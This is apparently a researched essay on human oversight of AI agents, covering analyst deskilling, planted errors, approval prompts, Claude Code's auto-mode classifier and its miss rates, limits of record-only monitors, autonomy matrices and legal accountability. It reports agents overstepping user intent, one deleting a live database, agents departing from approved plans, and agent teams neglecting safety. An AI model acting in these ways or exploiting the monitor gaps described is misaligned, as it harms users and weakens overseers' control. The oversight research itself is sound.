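Inattention is easier to reverse than loss of skill, since an analyst who becomes suspicious can start reading the logs again. Bainbridge observed that operators who no longer control a plant by hand become worse at it, although they need to be better than average when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong by then. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

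The clearest recent evidence of fading skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They compared only examinations done without AI, before and after the centers adopted it. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before adoption and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

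The study did not randomly assign patients or doctors, so a change in the mix of patients or in workload might explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a moving video also depends on fast visual recognition, while investigating an alert depends more on knowing where to look. The study is good evidence that experts can get worse within months, but it doesn't justify expecting the same six-point drop among security analysts.

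An experiment with programmers suggests that people who use AI can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one scored 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code. The quiz came right after the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who learned less would have caught up with more experience.

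*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that careless checking could harm later versions of an agent as well as the case at hand. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals such as user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor models that produce confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder. The paper reports no new data, and the size of the effect is unknown.

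### Where senior analysts would come from

If agents take over the routine alerts on which analysts learn the job, a SOC may not notice the consequences for years.

Suppose a SOC has 10 senior analysts and two leave each year. One in five entry-level recruits becomes a senior analyst after five years, so the SOC has to recruit 10 people a year to replace those who leave. It then automates triage and recruits only two a year. Nothing seems wrong for the next five years, because the earlier recruits are still being promoted. After that, the SOC gains one senior analyst every two and a half years. If a fifth of the senior analysts continue to leave each year, their number eventually falls to two.

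The SOC could hire experienced people from elsewhere, but not if every other SOC has made the same choice. Each company also has a reason to let others pay for training, since competitors can hire away the analysts they didn't train. Agents may reduce the number of senior analysts a SOC needs, and a good agent might teach juniors faster than routine alerts do, but nobody has followed a group of analysts long enough to know.

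Simulated incidents could replace some of the lost experience. Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behavior of a plant. She also warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

This gives a company a reason to keep some triage human even if agents do it better. People would do triage mainly to build the skills for other tasks, such as investigating what an agent missed or judging whether to trust it. The company would only need to give juniors enough varied alerts to learn from. This reason lasts only as long as those other tasks need skilled people, so it is a form of the reason of ability.

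### Planting test errors

Yin and colleagues propose making errors less rare by inserting a small share of tasks in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong, and paying a bonus for each one that a person corrects. If the company plants errors in 2% of closures, a $250 bonus makes a $5 check worthwhile (5 / 0.02 = 250), however reliable the agent is. The analyst would see two planted errors in her 100 daily checks, so the bonuses would cost at most $500 a day.

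Planted errors also measure what share of errors the analyst catches. If she caught 30 of the about 40 she would see in a month, the company would know that she misses roughly a quarter. She would need 4,000 working days to see that many real errors. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise the rate of computer failure artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Analysts are less likely to lose trust if the company tells them that it plants errors and reveals each one afterwards, since they can then separate the tests from the agent's real record. The company also has to make sure that a planted error can do no harm if the analyst misses it.

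Making the planted errors realistic is a harder problem. With the rates above, the analyst would see 200 planted errors for every real one. If the planted ones always involve an obviously wrong address, she'll get good at checking addresses but not necessarily at catching other errors. The mathematical guarantee depends on people who make an effort being as likely to correct an ordinary error as a planted one, but the most dangerous real errors may be of a kind nobody thought to plant.

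### Rotation and breaks

Rotating people between tasks should help with fading attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and enforced breaks, and Kunz and Le recommend rotation in a summary of their experiments written for managers. However, none of the six experiments tested rotation, and the support for it comes mainly from the older research on how quickly attention fades.

If people can watch effectively for only half an hour, changing jobs once a day won't be enough. But changing every half hour is a problem when the work takes time to pick up. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst who takes over a complicated investigation needs similar time, so rotation suits short, separate alerts better than long cases. Rotation also doesn't address automation bias, because a fresh analyst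 can still accept bad advice.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An analyst who writes down her own verdict before seeing the agent's can't simply agree with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The methods reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing its explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that picks its software by user satisfaction may remove the protection.

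Changing a meal is a small task, whereas investigating a ticket by hand took 15 minutes in the earlier triage example, compared with 8 using the agent. Asking for an independent verdict on every ticket would lose the time saved. A SOC could reserve independent verdicts for high-risk alerts and a random sample of the rest.

The SOC could also stop asking analysts to confirm the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the cases. This division would make errors more common in the analyst's queue, which should help her find them. However, nobody would then review the agent's confident mistakes, so the SOC would need another way to look for those, such as an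 independent monitor.

### Regular work without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work for people who oversee agents. Two experiments offer some support. In the other flight-simulator experiment of 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute periods of manual and automatic control and found no lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996) that a temporary return to manual control made people better at catching the software's failures afterwards.

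These experiments lasted hours, so they are weak evidence about skills that fade over months. No comparable trial has established how much practice a security analyst needs, and ten minutes a shift may be far too little for someone who runs a complicated investigation once a year.

Unaided practice adds fairly little time. If an analyst does one ticket in ten by hand, taking 15 minutes instead of the 8 she needs with the agent, her average rises to 8.7 minutes. She keeps using the skill, and the agent's answer can't influence her on those tickets. But if the agent errs once in 10,000 tickets and she does 10 a day by hand, she would catch one of its mistakes about every 1,000 working days. The company would still need to plant errors in the tickets she handles with the agent to find out whether she notices them.

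## Approving an AI agent's actions and plans

An approval prompt makes an agent stop before it acts and wait for a person to say yes or no, whereas an analyst who reviews closed alerts checks decisions an agent has already made. Suppose an agent is freeing up disk space at the accountant's company and wants to delete a folder named "old_exports". Its software shows the command to an administrator, who can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and all similar commands in future.

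All three reasons for keeping a task human could apply here. The administrator might recognize a dangerous command better than software does, might know from a colleague that the auditors still need the folder, and may be the only person entitled to give it up. Her judgment, knowledge and authority don't help much if she doesn't read the prompt.

### How software took over the prompts

Auto mode, the automated check that replaced most of Claude Code's prompts in August 2026, sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once, as do narrow commands the user has allowed in advance. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control lets the user undo them. Everything else, including most commands to the operating system and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language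 model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second pass reasons at more length about the actions the first one blocked. It cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

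The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so even a persuasive one can't affect its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the approval prompts back.

In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant, so she could judge better than the classifier whether she had agreed to an action.

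### One dangerous command among the prompts

To measure how well people review an agent's actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

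The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company also reported that 800 commands were stopped only by the classifier and six only by a person, so the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
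| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than a person alone.

If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through (13.6%), but they caught only six. That is 5% of the commands for which a second check matters most, compared with 15% of the ones the classifier blocked. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous to both the testers and the classifier.

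Whether half a percentage point is worth a reviewer's time depends on how much damage a missed command does. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the reviewer spends five seconds on each prompt. Keeping the reviewer alongside the classifier would catch one extra dangerous command in about 1.75 million prompts, which would take more than 2,400 hours to review. At $100 an hour, this is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous command costs more than about $240,000 on average.

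The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fading attention or complacency could explain the drop. But people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop may be because they make up more of the testers who get that far.

### How far the result carries

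Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to justify a change it was already making. The testers were working outside their own projects, so they had no files to lose and no colleagues to let down. A developer might well notice a command that would delete a month of her own work. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study also left out the cases where local knowledge is most useful, such as a harmless-looking command that deletes the one folder the auditors need. The 13.6% figure is good evidence about people clicking through prompts in unfamiliar code, but a careful administrator on her own servers could do much better.

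The company draws a similar line. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the harm done and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if the agents did just as much damage.

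People did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The session was short, so they had less time to grow careless, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so there was more to find. The prompts also described each action in plain language.

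For another group in the experiment, a language model reviewed each action first. It referred all seven bad actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked actions instead of referring them, none of the bad ones would have gone ahead, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 actions that the task required. A good automated check can therefore lose much of its value when it only refers actions to a person.

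Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. A user who likes the idea can add the call to the task, which a classifier has no authority to do for her.

### What a prompt leaves out

Many people avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, the classifier replaces little review.

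*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggests that approval prompts are part of the problem. The 2026 study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide well, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

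Even a complete description of an action may not be enough to judge it because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed may lie outside the action. An agent might copy customer records into a working folder and share that folder with a supplier an hour later. Both requests look ordinary, and the administrator can see the leak only if she remembers the first when the second arrives. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces don't support this kind of memory, although an approver needs to keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions.

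Showing people everything an agent does doesn't solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people who saw a long list of an agent's steps with summaries missed small errors that had large effects.

Warning people about the danger may not help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 73% knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents. These developers had about 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review, even after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but it evidently didn't make these developers careful enough to review more closely than the others. Developers in safety-critical work also reported more unreviewed approvals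 than other developers for six of seven types of action.

### Approving a plan instead

An agent can also present its whole plan before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, though the rejection rates alone don't prove it.

A plan contains many steps, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If she objects to each step with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, she will reject a 16-step plan with a probability of

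1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

The same level of scrutiny per step could therefore produce both figures. Rejecting a plan is also often a way to ask for a revision, such as a different design or a smaller change, while rejecting a command usually means that something is wrong with it. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. And people tend to request plans for large or sensitive jobs, where they would have more objections anyway.

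Plan review can be shallow too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or undo it later. *Waypoint* also cites another coding agent whose users approved 82% of its plans, so the rejection rate seems to vary a good deal with the product and its users.

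Even a careful reading of a plan can miss problems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error, such as the wrong server name in one command. A plan may also rest on an unstated false assumption. One of the practitioners described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Agents also don't always follow an approved plan.

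Felder and colleagues built a tool that addresses the second problem. It lists a plan's assumptions separately and labels each by what supports it, such as a file the agent has read or only the agent's own assertion. In a trial with 16 developers, more of the requests people made with the tool were about what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control and spent longer on the review. A trial with deliberately flawed plans could measure whether people using the tool also catch more errors.

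People's time is probably better spent approving an agent's plan than approving every command, because the plan shows how the steps fit together and they can review it while changes are still easy to make. Plan approval works best with a program that compares each action with the approved plan and stops the agent if it deviates.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People also supervise agents by watching them and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on usage from late 2025 and early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it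 stops.)

The company concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight and may be monitoring more actively. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* agrees that the change is a deliberate shift in strategy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't step in much more often.

Part of the rise could occur because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Their turns may also be longer. If, hypothetically, a beginner's turn has 10 actions and an expert's has 30, the beginner interrupts once in 200 actions and the expert once in about 330. The expert would then intervene less often per action, so the rate per turn is hard to interpret. The company also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

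Users also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is real oversight. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Felder and colleagues distinguish live monitoring from setting limits in advance, planning together and reviewing the result. They report that the experienced developers they interviewed rarely monitored live.

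Anthropic's more modest policy conclusion is that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily adding safety. This conclusion doesn't depend on experts watching closely, and the tester study supports it, at least for routine commands in long sessions.

### Two identical records

Li and colleagues instead ask what any checker, human or machine, would need to know to approve an action or plan. They use "anchor" to mean the point where outside information or human-authorized standards enter an autonomous system.

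Suppose an agent has to update a test server, which it reaches through the nickname "staging", but a technician redirected that nickname yesterday to the live server, which gives exactly the same responses. The agent reads, does and stores exactly what it would have without the redirect, but it no longer keeps to its goal because it is updating the live server.

A monitor that reads only the agent's complete record receives the same input in both cases, so it must reach the same verdict and be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help, however capable they are. Only information from outside the record, such as a verified identity for the server, can distinguish the cases. The agent that destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test database may have faced this kind of problem.

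The proof is short and sound, but it applies only if such a pair of cases is possible in the system under study, which the system's designers need to establish each time. It also concerns only certification, which requires a monitor that is never wrong. If nicknames lead to the wrong server once in 10,000 updates, a monitor that reads only the record could still be right the other 9,999 times, and it might catch many other problems.

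Li and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever. Such a program could also decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. This is a reason to keep checking a system while it runs. It doesn't give people an advantage over programs, since nobody has shown that people can decide this for every system either.

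### Does the outside information have to come from a person?

The argument about records doesn't establish that human judgment is a "structural requirement" of autonomous AI, as the paper's title calls it. An administrator who sees only the command "update staging" has the same information as the monitor, and she will approve it in both cases. She does better only if she looks up the nickname or remembers the technician's change.

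A program can also look up this information. Li and colleagues accept that data, sensors and automated verifiers can serve as anchors. For example, Claude Code's classifier now checks whether a destination for code is public, private or trusted before letting the agent send anything there.

The register of servers might be wrong, and so might any source used to check it, so at some point a person probably has to decide which source to trust. But she can decide this once, when the company sets up the register, and review it occasionally, so it doesn't follow that she has to approve each update.

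The paper's stronger argument for keeping a human role rests on authority. It considers only systems that serve human purposes, and it defines the goal as the standard set by a person or institution with the authority to set it. Given those premises, people have to remain in charge of the goal, however good the monitoring gets. Many readers will accept the premises, but they are claims about who should be in charge, which the mathematics doesn't prove. Automatic checks could apply the standard on every run, while a change to the server's purpose would go back to its owner.

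### How many steps between checks

Li and colleagues also give a rule for spacing the checks. Suppose each step is correct with a probability of at least p, provided that the earlier ones were. Then L steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least p^L. If the designer wants this to be at least t, the longest permissible stretch is

L* = floor(ln t / ln p)

where "floor" means rounding down. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the division gives about 13.5, so the agent can take 13 steps between checks. If better agents raise p to 0.99, the number rises to 68. If p stays at 0.95 but the designer wants a 90% chance of an error-free stretch, it falls to two.

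A target of 50% is lenient, since it allows errors in up to half of the stretches before anyone checks them. The rule also doesn't account for how good the checks are, which the paper models separately. In its example, a 100-step task has eight checks, each correcting 99% of the faulty stretches that reach it. The chance that at least one check fails is then at most 3.8%. That upper limit would rise to about 36% if each check corrected only 89%, and to about 99% if each corrected only 13.6%. The tester study can't supply the real values, because blocking a dangerous command is a different job from putting a task back on course. But the comparison shows that well-spaced checks achieve little if the checker approves almost everything.

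Scheduling checks by step count also treats all errors alike. If step 4 deletes the live database, a check after step 13 comes too late, so Li and colleagues call for an extra check before any serious irreversible action.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Under several schemes, who approves an action depends on how much harm it could do and whether it can be undone. AI companies, researchers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 favor human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. At other points, people could monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use AI to help them. In Singapore's government framework for agents, the triggers for approval are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits set by the user.

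A security autonomy matrix turns this into a table for a SOC. It sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each class one of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Then come levels at which the agent only advises, acts with approval for each action, acts alone within set limits, and acts alone with later audits. The difference between writing and deleting is whether the agent can reverse the change itself, in the same system, without a saved copy. In the case of the stolen account, the result might look like this:

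| Action | Class | What would undo it | Possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the login records | Read | Nothing to undo, though the records may be private | Acts alone, with later audits |
| Disconnect the accountant's laptop | Write | The agent reconnects it | Acts alone, for up to five laptops per incident |
| Email customers about the theft | Send | Nothing | A person approves the message |
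| Buy storage for the evidence | Spend | Perhaps a refund | Acts alone up to a fixed sum |
| Purge a phishing email from all mailboxes | Delete | Only a saved copy | A person approves the purge |

The Singapore approach is more flexible because it lets an organization choose among several kinds of oversight, but it leaves more to interpretation. The matrix is easier to turn into software permissions, and it names a person accountable for each workflow.

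An action can cause lasting harm even if it can be undone. An agent can pause payroll and restart it the next day, so the pause counts as a "write", but some employees may have missed their rent by then. The matrix therefore also accounts for how far the damage could spread and whether someone could reverse the action before that happens. Combinations of actions are harder to handle. Copying customer records and sharing a folder may each be within the agent's limits but could together expose the records, so a scheme that classifies single actions also needs a check that tracks where the data goes.

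Li and colleagues sort whole tasks instead, and also consider whether people disagree about the goal and how much accountability the decision carries. These additions cover decisions that are easy to reverse but that the agent still shouldn't make. For example, someone can reset an alert threshold in seconds, but while a threshold is in force, it determines how much risk customers bear.

People can write rules in advance and still leave most decisions for later. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules for four kinds of action very similar to those in the matrix: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, fewer than the people who had approved everything one by one. A company whose matrix requires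 approval in most cells could have the same problem.

### Fewer prompts, and how an agent earns more freedom

Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would eliminate nearly all prompts. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible, although a model made that estimate from limited context. In the earlier example, a person added one catch in 1.75 million prompts. If all the dangerous actions were among the irreversible 0.8%, she would have to read only about 14,000 prompts. Even at a full minute each, this would take less than a tenth of the time. One in 80 of the actions she reviewed would be dangerous, instead of one in 10,000, which should also help her stay alert.

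Someone other than the agent has to decide which actions are irreversible, because an agent that mistakes a live database for a test one will also classify deleting it as harmless.

Both the Singapore guidance and the matrix let an agent earn more autonomy through good performance. An agent that disconnects laptops correctly for three months, with a person approving each case, might then be allowed to do it alone. If an agent makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 50 clean cases, it might still be wrong as much as 6% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 to show that it errs less than once in 1,000. A short record may be enough for disconnecting laptops, which the help desk can reverse in minutes, but not for purging mail.

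A clean three-month record is also weak evidence of an agent's reliability if approvers overlook most of its mistakes. Approvers are more likely to miss mistakes after a permission expires, because the matrix then requires approval for every action, even reading a log, until somebody renews the permission. The flood of prompts is meant to hurry the renewal, but it can also cause approval fatigue. Before relying on such a record, a SOC could test its approvers with planted requests, much as it might test analysts with planted errors.

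## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose an AI agent closes the alert about the accountant's three o'clock login because her calendar lists a conference abroad that night, which would explain it. But she canceled the trip a week earlier. An analyst who reviews 100 closures that day approves this one. A month later, somebody offers the records of 40,000 of the company's customers for sale.

Asking who is accountable for this can mean four things: who had a preassigned duty to examine such logins, who had the power to disable the account, who must explain the failure to the customers, and who will pay for it or lose a job over it. In a small firm, one manager might fill all four roles. A company that uses agents can easily split them up or leave one unfilled.

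### Which parts software can carry

An agent can have a duty in the practical sense. The company can assign it to check every login from a new country within ten minutes and report any it can't explain, then measure how well it does this. Whether the agent feels bound by the assignment makes no difference to customers if it does the work.

An agent's power depends on its permissions. An agent that can disable accounts can stop the theft, while one with read-only tools can't, however good its judgment. Somebody has to grant these permissions and be able to withdraw them, so people still have power over the agent even when they don't use it.

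Software can do only part of the explaining. It can keep a complete log of what the agent searched and when, probably better than an analyst would. But the customers will also want to know why the company treated a calendar entry as proof of travel and why it let an agent close such alerts. People made those choices. The agent's own account of its reasons is weak evidence. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that an agent's after-the-fact explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, so builders need to design usable records instead of leaving the audit to the agent.

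Sanctions have several purposes, and sanctioning software can serve some of them. To prevent a repeat, the company can retrain the agent, restrict it or switch it off. But the agent cannot compensate the customers, because it owns nothing.

Courts fine companies even though companies can't suffer, so an AI agent's inability to suffer doesn't by itself make punishing it pointless. Fines work because companies have assets and because their owners and managers lose something when the company pays. Legislators could give agents assets too, for example by requiring insurance for each one, but the company running the agent would still pay the premiums. If the law also limited customers' claims to the insured sum, the company would have bought a cap on its own liability.

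### Naming a safety lead among AI agents

Giving an agent duty and power can be useful even when nobody can punish it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating 27 of the 100 test patients, the minimum needed to catch 95% of cases, brought the average to $1,445.

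The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program, by about 59 percentage points. With two of the less capable models, the difference was about one point for one and five points for the other.

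Coders tended to stay within their own part of the program. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they less often discovered that it was sending sick patients home. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

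In one version of the experiment, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Roughly three quarters of the gain came from more testing, discovery and fixing. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program and should fix problems in the others' parts didn't reliably work. A likely reason is that checking the whole program was the lead's main job, while coders who shared the responsibility had to fit it around their own work.

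The lead alone had uneven effects across models. Combining the lead with a written statement of the system's safety requirements worked most reliably, with a gain of about 32 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead alone helped inconsistently, and neglected problems explained less of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, so the results may not hold for other companies' models. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had noticed or ignored a problem.

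The safety lead had a duty and the power to carry it out, but it wasn't fully answerable to anyone, because no patient could demand an explanation from it or claim damages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that assigning a duty can work among machines, but not that machines can be accountable for the result.

A SOC could use the same idea. One agent might close the alert about the accountant's login as travel, while another closes the alert about the copied files as a scheduled export. A lead agent assigned to review closed alerts together, and allowed to reopen them, might detect that both involve the same account. If it didn't, the customers would have no more claim against it than against the other two agents.

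### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a British Columbia case, Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

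In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to claiming the chatbot was responsible for itself, which people often retell as the airline's own claim. He called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

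Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because it was reasonable to rely on the answer. The airline also gave no information about the nature of the chatbot and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on in its defense. A company with good records of testing might have done better. Rivers didn't decide that a company is liable for every mistake its software makes, and a small-claims decision like this one doesn't bind other courts.

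The customers whose records were stolen could find it harder to win compensation than Moffatt did. In a negligence claim, they would have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the theft. If the agent wrongly closes only one alert in 10,000, the company could argue that using it was more careful than relying on tired analysts. Even if no court ever accepts that software is legally responsible for its own actions, victims may go uncompensated when a carefully run system fails.

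### What the law requires now

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI. As Li and colleagues summarize it, designers of high-risk systems must let people oversee those systems effectively during use, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires organizations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

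Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. There, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before their deadline will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure the development of their employees' knowledge of AI, and now they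 have to support it.

An agent that only triages security alerts will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act counts some AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but one of its recitals excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The agent's status might change if the company also used it to assess the accountant's conduct at work, because tools that monitor and evaluate employees' behavior can also be high-risk.

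The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies more directly to the missed intrusion. It covers many medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, health and banking. Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve the organization's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National laws must also make it possible to hold these bodies liable for breaches of the directive's cybersecurity requirements. Managers have these duties whether a person or an agent closes the alerts, so they remain responsible for overseeing the triage even if they delegate it.

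US rules on cyber incidents deal mostly with the duty to explain. A public company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The four days run from the company's decision, so a wrongly closed alert doesn't trigger the deadline.

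Companies can reasonably disagree about which incidents are material. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, describes how Upbound Group voluntarily disclosed incidents in 2026 that it judged not material. An agent could estimate the losses and draft the filing, but the company is still responsible for the judgment and for any misleading statement.

The future of the disclosure rule is uncertain. Companies were still filing under it in June 2026, but five financial trade associations had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission in April to repeal or narrow it (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

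A separate US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (Nextgov, 2026) gave September as the target for the detailed rule. The rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

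### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

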